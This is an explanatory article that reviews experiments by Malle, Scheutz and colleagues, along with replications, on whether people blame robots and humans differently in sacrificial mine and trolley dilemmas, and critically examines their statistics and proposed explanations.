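# How people morally judge robots and humans in the same dilemma: the Tufts and Brown experiments

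## The question and the first experiments (2015)

The Tufts and Brown experiments are a series of online studies of how ordinary people judge robots morally. Each participant reads a short story in which a human or a robot must either let several people die or cause the death of one. The participant then answers questions about what the agent may do, or about the choice it made. Only the agent differs between versions of the story, so the answers can show whether people hold robots to the same standard as humans. The studies record public opinion about robots that nobody has yet built. They do not test how a real robot would behave, and they cannot settle how it ought to behave.

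Matthias Scheutz, who directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University, and Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, did this work as part of a larger project on "moral competence" in robots. The project's page, Tufts University's *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots*, lists the US Office of Naval Research as the funder and 2014 as the starting year. Scheutz led the project, and Malle's laboratory studied how people learn norms, judge one another and assign blame.

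Malle described the practical worry in an interview with Stacey (2014), for Brown University. A rescue robot hears two faint cries from the rubble of an earthquake, one from a child and one from an older adult. Which should it follow? Any answer leaves somebody waiting, and whoever builds the robot will want to know which answers the public could live with. People might simply carry over the rules they apply to a human rescuer, or they might have different ones for machines. In 2015 nobody had compared the two systematically. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, reported what they called the first such comparison. (Their co-authors were Thomas Arnold, John Voiklis and Corey Cusimano.)

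### From the trolley to the coal mine

They built their comparison on the trolley problem. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another, with five men working on the first and one on the second. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) gave the decision to a bystander at a switch. She asked why the bystander may turn the trolley, killing one to save five, when a surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient to supply organs for five others.

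A utilitarian judges an act by its consequences. One death is better than five, so the bystander may turn the trolley, and under stricter forms of the theory must. A deontologist holds that some acts, including killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would prevent something worse. How much this forbids depends on how the duty is worded. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021), a later paper from the same collaboration, describes the Kantian version as a demand never to cause a person's death, which rules out touching the switch. *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, a paper on judgments of self-driving cars, describes a narrower duty not to kill uninvolved people as a means to an end. Under the narrower wording, whether the bystander may act depends on how the one person dies. The death is a means if the person's body stops the trolley. If the five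 would be just as safe with the side track empty, the death is a side effect, and many deontologists would let the bystander act. This distinction comes up again below as a possible flaw in the experiment.

Komatsu and colleagues use the dilemma because it puts two norms in conflict. They say they are not trying to sort people into utilitarians and deontologists, as psychologists have often done with such stories, and they take no position on participants' mental processes. "Utilitarian" in these papers is therefore best read as a label for one of the two options.

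In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, a companion experiment, Scheutz and Malle give two reasons for writing a new story set in a coal mine instead of using the famous trolley scene. The mine is easier to picture, and a robot can replace the human in it without any other change. Readers would expect to find a repair robot inspecting a rail switch, but a robot that happened to be standing beside a tramline would need some explaining.

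In the mine dilemma, either a repairman or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is checking the rail system for the trains that carry miners through a coal mine. The agent notices that a train with four miners aboard has lost its brakes and steering. If it stays on its path, it will hit a massive wall and all four will die. The agent can switch the train onto a side rail, which would save the four but kill a single miner working there, who is wearing a headset against the noise of a power tool. The agent recognises all this and has to decide. Below, *action* means switching the train and *inaction* means leaving it on its path. The text does not describe the robot's appearance.

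### Three kinds of judgment

Most earlier experiments with dilemmas stopped at one question, whether the sacrifice would be acceptable. Malle and colleagues asked about three things.

A *norm judgment* concerns what an agent may or should do, and people can make it before the agent acts. For example, a participant who has read only as far as the decision might answer that the robot is morally permitted to switch the train. People make the other two judgments after learning what the agent did. For a *wrongness judgment*, the participant learns, for example, that the robot switched the train, and then chooses between "morally wrong" and "not morally wrong". For a *blame judgment*, the participant rates how much blame the agent deserves on a slider from none at all to the most possible, which the researchers score from 0 to 100. A participant might give a score of 40 to a repairman who let the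 four miners die.

These judgments can differ. Scheutz and Malle cite the philosopher Williston's argument that a person caught in a dilemma may do something wrong and still not deserve blame for it. Blame also draws on more information than the other two judgments. According to Komatsu and colleagues, a person deciding how much to blame an agent considers whether it meant to break the norm, whether it could have avoided doing so, and what its reasons were.

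That makes blame the more awkward question to ask about a robot, because blaming a robot presupposes that it can weigh reasons and could have chosen otherwise. Malle and Scheutz reported in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, a 2016 follow-up, that about 30% of participants in the original studies rejected the idea of an artificial moral agent. These participants typically wrote that the robot is just a machine, and the research group later called this refusal moral disqualification. The remaining participants explained their judgments of the robot much as others explained their judgments of the human, mentioning how many people lived or died, whether the act was permissible, and whether the agent had a choice.

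### The design

Malle and colleagues recruited participants online and randomly assigned them to four groups. Half read about the repairman and half about the robot. Within each half, some learned that the agent had acted and others that it had not. Each experiment had just under 160 participants, or about forty per group. Participants also typed reasons for their answers.

In a second round, each participant imagined the other agent, robot or repairman, in the same position and making the same decision, and judged that too. The first-round answers are cleaner because participants did not yet know that a comparison was coming. Someone who judges both agents can see what the researchers are studying, and may try to be consistent or feel invited to find a difference. All the figures in the next two parts come from the first round.

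### What people answered

In Experiment 1, 157 people made a norm judgment and then a blame judgment. Of those who read about the repairman, 65% said that switching the train was permissible, compared with 78% of those who read about the robot. The p-value was .08, above the usual cut-off of .05. This means that if people applied the same norm to both agents, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about eight times in a hundred. Komatsu and colleagues later reanalysed the data from 127 of these participants and found a narrower gap, 73.5% for the robot against 65.4% for the human, with a p-value of .36. They do not say why they used fewer participants, but they may have left out anyone who had disqualified the robot, as they did in their own experiments. Both analyses give only weak evidence that people apply different norms to robots and humans.

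The wording of the result is also a problem. In the abstract of the 2015 paper, Malle and colleagues wrote that people "more strongly expected" robots to make the sacrifice, but participants in Experiment 1 judged whether the sacrifice was permissible. Someone can think a robot is permitted to switch the train without thinking that it should.

The blame ratings in Experiment 1 were closer to what the researchers were looking for. The repairman received an average of 47.7 points of blame for action and 24.7 for inaction, while the robot received 41.5 and 34.3. Nearly two thirds of the people who judged the repairman had said that he was permitted to switch the train, yet their average blame for doing so was almost halfway up the scale. The researchers would have missed this if they had asked only about permissibility.

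Experiment 2, with 159 people, replaced the norm judgment with a judgment of whether the agent's choice was morally wrong. More people faulted the repairman for switching the train (49%) than for leaving it alone (15%). The pattern reversed for the robot, with 13% faulting it for switching the train and 30% for leaving it alone. Scheutz and Malle report that this reversal was statistically significant (z = 3.4, p < .001).

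The groups were small, so the percentages can be misleading. If the groups were about equal in size, about twenty people condemned the repairman's action and five the robot's, while about six condemned the repairman's inaction and twelve the robot's. The first difference is hard to dismiss, but the second is only about six people, and the idea that a robot has a duty to sacrifice the one depends on it. Of those who read about a robot that let four miners die, 70% did not call its decision wrong.

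Blame showed a similar pattern in Experiment 2. The repairman's average was 59.9 when he acted and 11.7 when he did not, while the robot's was 39.7 when it acted and 29.2 when it did not.

### Working out the interaction

The paper became known for finding a human-robot asymmetry in blame. This means that the blame for action minus the blame for inaction was larger for one agent than for the other. Statisticians call this kind of difference an interaction effect.

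In Experiment 2, the gap is 48.2 points for the human repairman (59.9 − 11.7) and 10.5 points for the robot (39.7 − 29.2), a difference of 37.7 points. In Experiment 1, the gap is 23.0 points for the human and 7.2 for the robot, a difference of 15.8.

| Average blame (0–100) | Action | Inaction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, human | 47.7 | 24.7 | 23.0 |
| Experiment 1, robot | 41.5 | 34.3 | 7.2 |
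| Experiment 2, human | 59.9 | 11.7 | 48.2 |
| Experiment 2, robot | 39.7 | 29.2 | 10.5 |

Malle and colleagues report no interaction test for the full sample of Experiment 1, so one has to estimate whether 15.8 points is more than noise. In later American and Japanese data, Komatsu and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 33 points for blame after an action. With that much scatter and forty people in a group, each average is uncertain by about 5 points, and a figure that combines four such averages is uncertain by about 10. The 37.7 points of Experiment 2 are between three and four times their uncertainty, which is solid evidence, while the 15.8 points of Experiment 1 are about one and a half times theirs, which is only suggestive. This calculation is rough because the standard deviation comes from a different study, but it would have to be much smaller to change the conclusion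 about Experiment 1.

The 37.7-point asymmetry in Experiment 2 is also the sum of two differences between the robot and the repairman. The robot received 20.2 points less blame for action and 17.5 points more for inaction. Participants were therefore more lenient towards a robot that sacrificed the one person and harsher towards a robot that did not, by nearly equal amounts. In Experiment 1 the corresponding differences were 6.2 and 9.6 points.

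Severity towards the robot's inaction is what Malle and colleagues put in their abstract, where they wrote that people blamed robots more than humans for not making the utilitarian choice. That is correct. It is easy to slide from there to a different claim, that people blame a robot more for standing by than for acting, and the averages do not support that one. In both experiments the robot received slightly *more* blame for action than for inaction, by 7.2 and 10.5 points. (By the same rough reckoning, neither gap is large enough to rule out chance, so "about equal" is the safest description.)

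In the 2016 follow-up, Malle and Scheutz summarised their earlier finding as people "blame robots more for inaction than action" and blame humans more for action than inaction. The 2015 blame ratings support only the claim about humans. The claim about robots does match the wrongness answers in Experiment 2, where 30% condemned the robot's inaction and 13% its action, so perhaps the summary confused the two measures. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, a later paper by other researchers, describes the 2015 result more carefully, with robots receiving almost as much blame for refraining as for acting.

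The distinction matters for anyone applying the result. If people blamed robots more for inaction than for action, a manufacturer that wanted to avoid blame would have its robot switch the train. By the 2015 averages, switching would not reduce the blame and might increase it slightly.

### The second judgment, and a doubt about the story

The second-round answers depended on which agent came first. Malle and colleagues found such order effects in 2015. The companion experiment by Scheutz and Malle, with 199 people and a reworded mine dilemma, shows in detail what these effects can look like.

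Among participants who judged the repairman first, 14% called his inaction wrong, compared with 35% of those who judged the robot before him. Order had the opposite effect on judgments of the robot's action, which 33% condemned when the robot came first and 24% when it came after the repairman. Scheutz and Malle speculate that thinking about a robot makes people hold the human to a higher standard, so a man who lets four people die looks worse to participants who have already pictured a machine doing the same. The experiment could not test this explanation. Judging the robot first raised the share of people who condemned the repairman's inaction by 21 points, which is more than the 15-point difference between human and robot inaction in Experiment 2.

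The first-round answers in the companion experiment raise a more serious doubt, because they did not show the asymmetry. Participants called action wrong more often than inaction (36% against 16%) and blamed it more (41.6 points against 21.5), and it made no difference whether the agent was a human or a robot.

Scheutz and Malle had deliberately changed the story so that the train slows down *because* it hits the single miner, which makes his death plainly the means of saving the four. They had understood his death in the 2015 story as a side effect, but later conceded that the wording in Experiment 2 was slightly ambiguous and allowed either reading. Participants might have thought that the repairman was using the miner as a means, but that the robot was merely caught in a situation with a bad side effect. They would then have been applying one norm to what they took to be two different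 acts, rather than different norms to the same act. In support of this explanation, the answers about the human were similar in the two studies, while the answers about the robot changed.

I would not put much weight on it yet, if only because the reworded story differed in other ways too. 

The agent now directed the train "toward the single miner", which draws attention to the victim. The text also said that miners "can be saved" and "would survive", which draws attention to the rescue. Scheutz and Malle acknowledged that the wording about saving lives might have influenced people's answers. Any of these changes could have removed the asymmetry, and because they were all made at once, their effects cannot be separated. Scheutz and Malle proposed a new version of the story in which the death could only be a side effect, to see whether the 2015 result would return.

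In the 2015 paper, Malle and colleagues asked for replications with other dilemmas. Both of their experiments relied on a single story, and the larger and clearer of the two effects came from 159 people.

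## Replications with other robots, wordings and countries

The 2015 story didn't describe the robot's appearance. One participant might have pictured R2-D2 and another HAL, so nobody could tell which kind of robot the answers were about. Malle and Scheutz, with John Voiklis and the design researcher Jodi Forlizzi, therefore ran the mine dilemma again in 2016 with drawings beside the text. They also varied only one phrase in the story, unlike in the companion experiment.

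An artist drew four agents: a human repairman, a humanoid robot, a plainly mechanical robot, and a stationary artificial intelligence that watches the mine through surveillance cameras. The text was identical for the two robots, so any difference in how people judged them could only come from the drawings or chance.

### Three experiments with drawings

In Experiment 1, half of the 633 participants read that the agent had to decide whether to "switch the train onto the side rail", and the other half read "direct the train toward the single miner", the phrase from the companion experiment. The miner's death was a side effect in both versions.

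With the neutral phrase, the asymmetry returned. The human received 47.9 points of blame for action and 27.8 for inaction, while the mechanical robot received 24.0 and 31.4 (p = .014 for the interaction). This was the first time a robot received more blame for inaction than for action. The asymmetry disappeared with the phrase that pointed at the victim.

A few words were enough to remove the effect, even though the miner died in the same way. That weakens the idea that the companion experiment came out differently because it made his death a means of saving the others. It also limits how widely the finding applies, since news coverage of a real accident would be unlikely to omit the victim.

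Experiment 2, the largest of the three with 941 people, did not reproduce the result even with the neutral phrase. Participants blamed every agent more for action than for inaction. The gap was 18.1 points for the human and 13.4 for the mechanical robot, a difference in the expected direction but well within chance. Malle and Scheutz called this a failure to replicate and published it in full.

For Experiment 3, Malle and Scheutz recruited 423 people, kept only the neutral wording and changed the intervention so that the agent had to open a chute and drop a heavy cart onto the tracks to slow the train. Some participants saw a drawing and others read the text alone. Among those who only read, the human received 53.0 points for action and 22.3 for inaction, and the robot received 26.4 for each. Malle and Scheutz report this interaction as F(1,175) = 3.55, p = .031. An F of that size ordinarily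 corresponds to a p of about .06. A one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, would give .031. Such a test is defensible when earlier work has predicted the direction, but they do not mention using one, and their other p-values are two-sided. The version with drawings gave p = .08 for the mechanical robot. Experiment 3 therefore supports the asymmetry less firmly than the reported .031 suggests.

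From 2016 onwards, the human-robot asymmetry appeared in judgments of blame but not reliably in judgments of wrongness. In 2015 more people had condemned the robot's inaction than its action, with the reverse for the human, but this reversal did not reach significance in any of the three new experiments. It came closest in Experiment 2, among participants who saw a series of four drawings (p = .06), but the trend was not significant when Malle and Scheutz analysed all four agents. In Experiment 3, 24% judged the mechanical robot's inaction wrong and 18% its action, compared with 20% and 25% for the human (p = .31). Malle and Scheutz add that other recent studies in their laboratory had usually found the reversal only weakly or not at all.

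### Does the robot's appearance matter?

Malle and Scheutz concluded that people show the asymmetry only towards a mechanical-looking robot, and described this as the first demonstration that a robot's appearance affects moral judgments about it. They based this on Experiment 1, where moral judgments of the mechanical robot differed significantly from those of the human, but judgments of the humanoid robot did not.

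These results do not establish that the two robots differed from each other. Blame for action minus blame for inaction was 20.1 points for the human, 10.3 for the humanoid and −7.4 for the mechanical robot. The humanoid's score was somewhat nearer the human's, but the direct comparison of the two robots gave p = .11. For Experiment 3, Malle and Scheutz compare each robot with the human but report no test of one robot against the other.

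The results for the stationary AI also conflict with the idea that a human shape makes people apply human standards. The AI looked nothing like a person, yet participants blamed it more for action than for inaction, as they did the human repairman. If shape were the reason, their judgments of the AI should have differed most from their judgments of the repairman. Malle and Scheutz say they have no ready explanation, but they suspect that most people have no mental picture of an "AI" and fall back on what would be right or wrong for anyone.

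In *Moral Uncanny Valley*, a Helsinki group (Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis, 2021) tested whether the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at things that look almost human, affects moral judgment. They showed participants one of four faces next to a set of sacrificial dilemmas. The faces were a man, Honda's clearly mechanical robot Asimo, the android Sonny from the film *I, Robot*, and a blend of Sonny with a human face. Participants rated how moral the agent's decision was from 1 to 7. In a sample of 150 people at a Finnish public library and another of 398 online, they rated the decisions of Sonny and the blend as less moral than those of the man and Asimo. Whether the agent had sacrificed the one person or refused to made no reliable difference.

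This nearly reverses the 2016 pattern, in which participants judged the humanoid robot much like the human and the mechanical robot differently. Here, the obviously robotic Asimo was judged much like the human, while the humanlike robots were judged differently.

Laakasuo (2023), in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, repeated the test with 624 people and photographs of whole bodies. When the agent sacrificed one person, participants again rated the creepier robots' decisions lower than those of the human and a pleasant-looking robot (p = .04). When the agent refused, they rated the creepier robots' decisions higher (p = .02), which Laakasuo had not predicted. A rather mechanical robot, only the second creepiest of the set, contributed most to both effects. In a second study, 221 people saw computer-generated faces, and the faces made no difference.

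Laakasuo lists several reasons why these results might differ from those of Malle and Scheutz. The Helsinki studies asked how moral the decision was instead of how much blame the agent deserved, and the successful ones used pictures more realistic than artists' drawings. They also used harsher dilemmas, in which the agent is personally involved in the killing, and Laakasuo considers this the most likely explanation. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Appearance probably affects moral judgment, but the evidence is not yet enough to predict the direction of the effect for a given robot.

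### Japan and the United States

All the Tufts and Brown participants up to this point had come from American online samples. Takanori Komatsu of Meiji University had tested a translated mine dilemma on Japanese students in 2016 and did not find the asymmetry, but his methods differed from the original in several ways. He then joined Malle and Scheutz for a closer comparison. One professional translated the story into Japanese, another translated it back without seeing the original, and the researchers reconciled the two English texts.

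In Experiment 1, Komatsu and colleagues analysed answers from 503 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing service. The interaction effect for blame was in the same direction as in earlier experiments but narrowly missed significance (p = .06). The robot and the human received about equal blame for action. For inaction, the robot received 30.4 points and the human 22.0, a difference that was significant on its own.

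Experiment 2 tested both countries at the same time, with 712 Japanese students and 422 Americans in the final analysis. The researchers wanted a harder choice than the rail switch, so they used the chute again. Opening it drops a load onto the tracks and sends a worker falling to his death. For inaction, the robot received 23.7 points and the human 14.3. For action, the robot received 42.4 and the human 41.2. The interaction was significant (p = .02), and there was no sign that it differed between countries.

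However, the extra blame for the robot's inaction was smaller in the United States than in Japan (d = 0.24 and 0.42, where d is the difference in standard deviations), and the American effect was not significant by itself. Komatsu and colleagues point out that the American sample was smaller, and that two earlier American data sets with the chute story, one of them unpublished, had given effects of 0.43 and 0.42.

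They also looked separately at participants who had said that opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the agent had left it shut. Blame for inaction makes most sense coming from these participants, because they thought the agent was allowed to act. In both countries, they blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human (d = 0.53). This is the paper's strongest evidence for the asymmetry, although the researchers ran the analysis after the American result had disappointed them.

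The norm judgments did differ by country. Japanese participants were more permissive toward the robot than the human in both experiments. 64.7% said the robot could switch the train, compared with 54.8% for the human, and 50.6% said the robot could open the chute, compared with 39.7% for the human. Americans judged the two similarly on the chute, with 54.8% for the robot and 56.8% for the human. Komatsu and colleagues had expected this because earlier research had linked Japanese reluctance to sacrifice a person to the long-lasting relationships people there tend to have, and a robot has no such relationships to damage.

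The table gives the average blame from 2016 and 2021. The last column shows the asymmetry, which is the human's gap minus the robot's.

| Experiment | Human, action | Human, inaction | Robot, action | Robot, inaction | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Exp. 1 (neutral wording) | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 | 27.5 |
| 2016, Exp. 2 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | 4.7 |
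| 2016, Exp. 3 (text only) | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 30.7 |
| 2016, Exp. 3 (drawings) | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 | 22.8 |
| 2021, Exp. 1 (Japan) | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 | 10.4 |
| 2021, Exp. 2 (Japan and US) | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 | 8.2 |

The asymmetry is smaller in the 2021 rows than in the 2016 rows, and it has a different source. In the 2016 rows it comes mostly from leniency toward the robot, which got 16 to 27 points less blame than the human for acting and only 4 to 7 points more for not acting. In the 2021 rows that leniency is gone, and only the extra blame for the robot's inaction remains. Differences in the countries and stories may explain some of the change, but much of it probably comes from which participants the researchers counted.

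### People who refuse to judge a robot

The researchers infer moral disqualification from the reasons people type after each judgment, without asking them directly whether they accept the robot as a moral agent. They look for statements that the robot is just a machine, that it has no conscience or conscious thought, or that the blame belongs to its programmers.

In 2016, pairs of coders read these answers. Komatsu and colleagues instead used a program to search for keywords, and then two of them checked its output. The program and the humans agreed in more than 90% of cases. In Experiment 2, agreement corrected for chance was good for the American answers (.89) but lower for the Japanese ones (.69). The method also misses people who hold the view but don't write it down.

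People refuse to blame artificial agents more often than they refuse to make other moral judgments about them. In the three 2016 experiments, between 23% and 36% of people judging an artificial agent rejected it as a target of blame, compared with 12% to 17% for wrongness. People object least to norm judgments. In Experiment 2 of the 2021 paper, under 5% of people in either country objected to the question of what the robot was permitted to do, while 16.7% of the Japanese and 23.8% of the Americans objected to blaming it. Counting refusals on either question, the rates were 18.7% in Japan and 25.1% in the United States (p = .04). In the first Japanese experiment the rate was 16.3%, about half the American average of 32% in 2016. Both comparisons found fewer refusals in Japan, but Experiment 2, the more direct comparison, found the smaller difference and relied on the less reliable Japanese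 coding.

These refusals distort the averages, because people who think a machine cannot deserve blame tend to leave the slider at zero. If one in three of those who judged the mechanical robot in Experiment 1 of 2016 did so, leaving them out would raise the robot's average blame by half, from 24.0 to 36.0 for action and from 31.4 to 47.1 for inaction. (The true rejection rate was close to one in three, though not everyone who objects gives a zero.) The human's scores were 47.9 for action and 27.8 for inaction. The robot would then get 12 points less blame than the human for acting and 19 points more for not acting, so the difference between them would come more from severity towards the robot's inaction than from leniency towards its action. The asymmetry would change little, from 27.5 points to 31.2.

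The real data showed much the same pattern. Malle and Scheutz report that the asymmetry in Experiment 1 stayed the same when they excluded the 56 people who had rejected the robot. Among participants who saw a single drawing, the robot had seemed to get less blame than the human overall (27.8 points against 38.7), but that difference disappeared after the exclusion. Their 2016 averages include everyone. Komatsu and colleagues removed people who rejected the robot before analysing blame, so the test in their first experiment covers about 464 people rather than 503.

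Malle and Scheutz regard the filtered results as the cleanest comparison, since a zero from someone who rejects the question is not really a low rating. But no equivalent filter applies to participants who read about the repairman. The comparison is therefore between everyone who judged the human and only those who were willing to judge the robot, and random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups are alike. In Experiment 2 of 2016, people also rejected the agent more often after inaction than after action. Filtering therefore removes more zeros from the inaction group and raises its average further, which can exaggerate the effect the researchers are looking for.

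### How large is the effect?

The best single estimate comes from the published version of Scheutz and Malle's chapter *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (2021), an early draft of which contained the companion experiment. According to Komatsu and colleagues, Scheutz and Malle pooled a series of studies with more than 3,000 American participants and found an average interaction effect of d = 0.25. Participants blamed humans and robots differently only when the agent did not intervene.

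An effect of d = 0.25 is small by convention. In the first Japanese experiment, an asymmetry of 10.4 points on the blame scale corresponded to d = 0.18, so d = 0.25 should mean roughly 14 points. The larger of the two 2015 experiments found an asymmetry of 37.7 points.

A study with four equal groups needs about 500 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. The 2015 experiments had fewer than 160 each, which gave them about a one in three chance. In Experiment 2 of 2016, about 235 people judged the human or the mechanical robot with neutral wording. That gave the study about a 50% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, so the failed replication is unsurprising. The small samples in 2015 also suggest that the figure from that year was inflated, because a modest effect reaches significance in a small study only when chance makes it look large.

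The same series of studies overturned part of the original conclusion. The 2015 paper was subtitled *People Apply Different Moral Norms to Human and Robot Agents*, but Komatsu and colleagues report that the norms for humans and robots were indistinguishable in the replications. The abstract of the 2021 chapter therefore states that people impose the same norms on both but judge their decisions differently. Only the Japanese samples still show a difference in norms. All of these figures come from one research group and its collaborators, who had not yet published the replications when Komatsu and colleagues cited them.

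### A different pattern from China

In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Zhang and colleagues (2023), an independent team, report a result that appears to contradict the asymmetry. They gave 626 students at their university in China trolley stories in which the agent was either a railway worker or "an artificial intelligence program". In their first experiment, with 195 students, the program received more blame than the worker (44.0 points against 31.6, p = .001), whether or not the agent had diverted the trolley. The students did not rate the program's behaviour as more wrong or less permissible. Zhang and colleagues interpret the extra blame as an aversion to machines making moral decisions at all.

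The experiment differs from the mine studies in three relevant ways. Its agent was a program rather than a robot, and Malle and Scheutz had found that people judge a disembodied AI much as they judge a human. The story also described the agent as directing the trolley toward the single person, which is similar to the wording that had removed the asymmetry in 2016. Finally, the students gave ratings without reasons, so nobody can tell how many of them would have disqualified the program.

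The extra blame did not recur either. In a second experiment, the agent could save five people only by pushing someone off a footbridge, and the 194 students blamed the worker and the program alike, more for pushing (53.2) than for holding back (38.1). In a third, 236 students judged both the trolley and footbridge stories, and average blame for the two agents was again the same. In the trolley story, the worker received 47.7 points for action and 34.0 for inaction, while the program received 44.4 for each. This asymmetry of 13.6 points is close to the pooled American estimate, but with about sixty students in each group it could still be due to chance. In the first experiment, the asymmetry was about 5 points in the opposite direction.

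## Why people blame humans and robots differently

In the replications outside Japan, people said much the same about what a repairman and a repair robot are permitted to do, but they tended to blame the robot more than the repairman for letting the four miners die. Researchers have offered four explanations for this difference, which overlap but lead to different predictions.

In 2015, Malle and colleagues thought that people apply different norms to robots than to humans. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* cites their paper, and a 2016 follow-up by John Voiklis and colleagues, as evidence that people expect artificial agents to make the utilitarian choice and may even consider them obliged to. If so, people asked what the agent should do, before they learn what it did, should answer differently for robots and humans.

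Alternatively, people may apply the same norms to humans and robots but accept different justifications. A soldier can say that a commander gave the order, but people may not accept that justification for a machine. If so, people should agree on what the human and the robot ought to do but blame them differently, and removing the human's justification should reduce the difference in blame.

People might also see the repairman's inaction as justified because the choice is difficult. They can imagine standing at the switch and being unable to kill someone, so they forgive him for doing nothing, but they make no such allowance for the robot because they cannot imagine being it. If this empathy explanation is right, the difference in blame should appear only for inaction and should shrink when people can picture the robot finding the decision hard.

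Finally, people may see less of a mind in a robot. Bigman and Gray (2018) argued that people often think morality requires a full human mind, one that can both think and feel, and that machines may therefore seem unqualified to make moral decisions. If so, people who credit a robot with more mental abilities should judge it more as they judge a human.

### The drone strike

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) used a military dilemma to separate the effect of norms from that of justifications. An Air Force pilot is remotely flying a drone over a terrorist compound. Two suicide bombers are about to leave for a crowded area, where they will very likely kill dozens of people. A missile would almost certainly stop them, and military lawyers and commanders have approved the strike. Then the pilot notices a child playing inside the blast radius, and a computer simulation estimates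 an 80% risk of killing the child. The pilot either launches the missile or cancels the strike. In a second version, a fully autonomous drone makes this choice, and in a third, an AI "decision agent" does.

In Study 1, which had 720 participants, people blamed the pilot more than the drone and the AI for cancelling, which put dozens of people at risk to spare one child. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people wanted machines to be more utilitarian than humans. In a later talk, *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*, Malle reported that people blamed the pilot more for cancelling than for launching, by d = 0.55 in Study 1 and d = 0.58 in Study 2. People blamed the machines about equally for either decision.

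These comparisons leave out participants who refused to judge a machine morally. In Study 1, 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone refused. Perhaps the word "drone" brings to mind equipment that somebody else controls. Excluding half of a group could understate how differently the wider public would judge humans and machines.

In Studies 2 and 3, participants also said what the agent should do. Between 80% and 83% said it should launch the missile, with little difference between the pilot, the drone and the AI. This is strong evidence against the norm explanation, at least for this story. It is not quite conclusive, because the percentages do not measure how strongly people thought the agent should launch. Some may have seen launching as a duty, and others as the better of two bad options.

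Malle and colleagues concluded that if the norm, the outcome and the intention are the same for two agents but the blame is not, people must be crediting them with different justifications. One obvious justification is the commanders' approval. A pilot who launches is doing what superiors have approved, so people blame the pilot less, while a pilot who cancels is going against them and is blamed more. People less readily see a machine as part of a chain of command, so the approval neither reduces its blame for launching nor increases its blame for cancelling.

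Participants' written reasons gave this some support, since they mentioned the chain of command less often when explaining their blame for a machine. But even in the group that mentioned it most, only 37.5% did so. Either most people had something else in mind, or the chain of command influenced them without their mentioning it.

A more direct test used a new version in which the pilot checks again with the lawyers and commanders, who confirm that they could support either option and authorise the pilot to decide. The pilot can then no longer be obeying or defying anyone. The gap between blame for cancelling and blame for launching shrank, as the justification explanation predicts.

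The changed story freed the pilot, but participants also learned from it that military experts found cancelling acceptable, and that alone could reduce the blame for it. The groups were also fairly small. Each had between 83 and 90 people, according to the figures in Malle's talk, so the difference between two gaps is uncertain by about 0.2 standard deviations. With groups of that size, researchers could probably tell whether a gap of 0.58 had vanished, but they could not reliably tell whether it had halved.

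*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) examined a non-military case, in which people judged someone who had behaved selfishly after taking advice. They held the person less responsible when the advice came from a human than when it came from an AI, although they punished both equally. Instructions from a human seem to be a better excuse than instructions from a machine. The evidence is modest because this part of the analysis was exploratory and concerned people who listen to machines, not machines that make decisions.

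People may not apply the same norms to humans and machines everywhere. The Japanese samples showed some difference even in the mine dilemma, and Malle warned in the talk that other domains, such as health care, might be different. Laakasuo describes research in which people accepted a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but rejected the same decision by a machine, although the circumstances and results were identical. Yet they allowed both human and machine nurses to disobey an order that might violate a patient's autonomy. Neither a general dislike of machines making moral decisions nor a general wish for machines to be utilitarian would produce that pattern.

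### Imagining the repairman's choice

The chain of command cannot explain the difference in blame in the mine dilemma, because nobody has given the repairman any orders. In the 2021 version of their chapter, Scheutz and Malle concluded that empathy provides the justification instead. Malle proposed the same explanation in the talk.

The drone studies pose a difficulty for this explanation. A pilot who cannot bring themselves to fire a missile near a child is surely as easy to sympathise with as a repairman who cannot bring himself to redirect a train, yet the pilot received more blame for holding back, not less. The two results can be reconciled if sympathy counts for little when commanders have approved an action and four in five people think it should go ahead. In the mine dilemma, nobody has approved anything, and far fewer people see one option as clearly right. But the explanation is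 incomplete until somebody can say how strong a norm has to be to outweigh sympathy.

Malle reported a direct test of the empathy explanation, in which researchers added a few words to the mine story so that the robot "struggles with the difficult decision" while time runs short. If people withhold sympathy because they cannot imagine a robot finding the choice hard, this should reduce the extra blame it receives. The robot's extra blame for inaction, compared with the human's, was d = 0.25, which Malle contrasted with about 0.60 in earlier studies.

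The baseline of 0.60 may make this drop look larger than it is. Komatsu and colleagues found an effect of only d = 0.24 for inaction among Americans, using a story that did not mention any struggle. The effect varies so much between studies that a single result of 0.25 could reflect the new wording, the particular sample or chance. A convincing test would randomly assign several hundred people to read about either a struggling robot or an ordinary one.

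Describing a robot as struggling with a decision also implies that it understands what is at stake, weighs its options and perhaps suffers. People who then blame it less may sympathise with it or may simply believe it has a richer mind, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

Malle also counted how often participants in nine studies mentioned the difficulty of the decision when they explained their blame. The chart in the talk only goes up to 25%, so at least three quarters of every group did not mention it. This does not refute the empathy explanation, because people often can't say what influenced their judgments, but it means the explanation relies on a process that most participants never described.

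Some of the best support comes from a different dilemma. In studies that Laakasuo summarises, a rescuer at sea can save either two drunk people who caused the emergency or a single innocent victim. People judged a rescue robot's decision as bad if it saved the two who caused the accident, but they did not judge a human lifeguard more harshly for one choice than for the other. One would expect people to give this latitude to someone whose predicament they can imagine. The result also conflicts with the idea that people always want robots to save the greater number.

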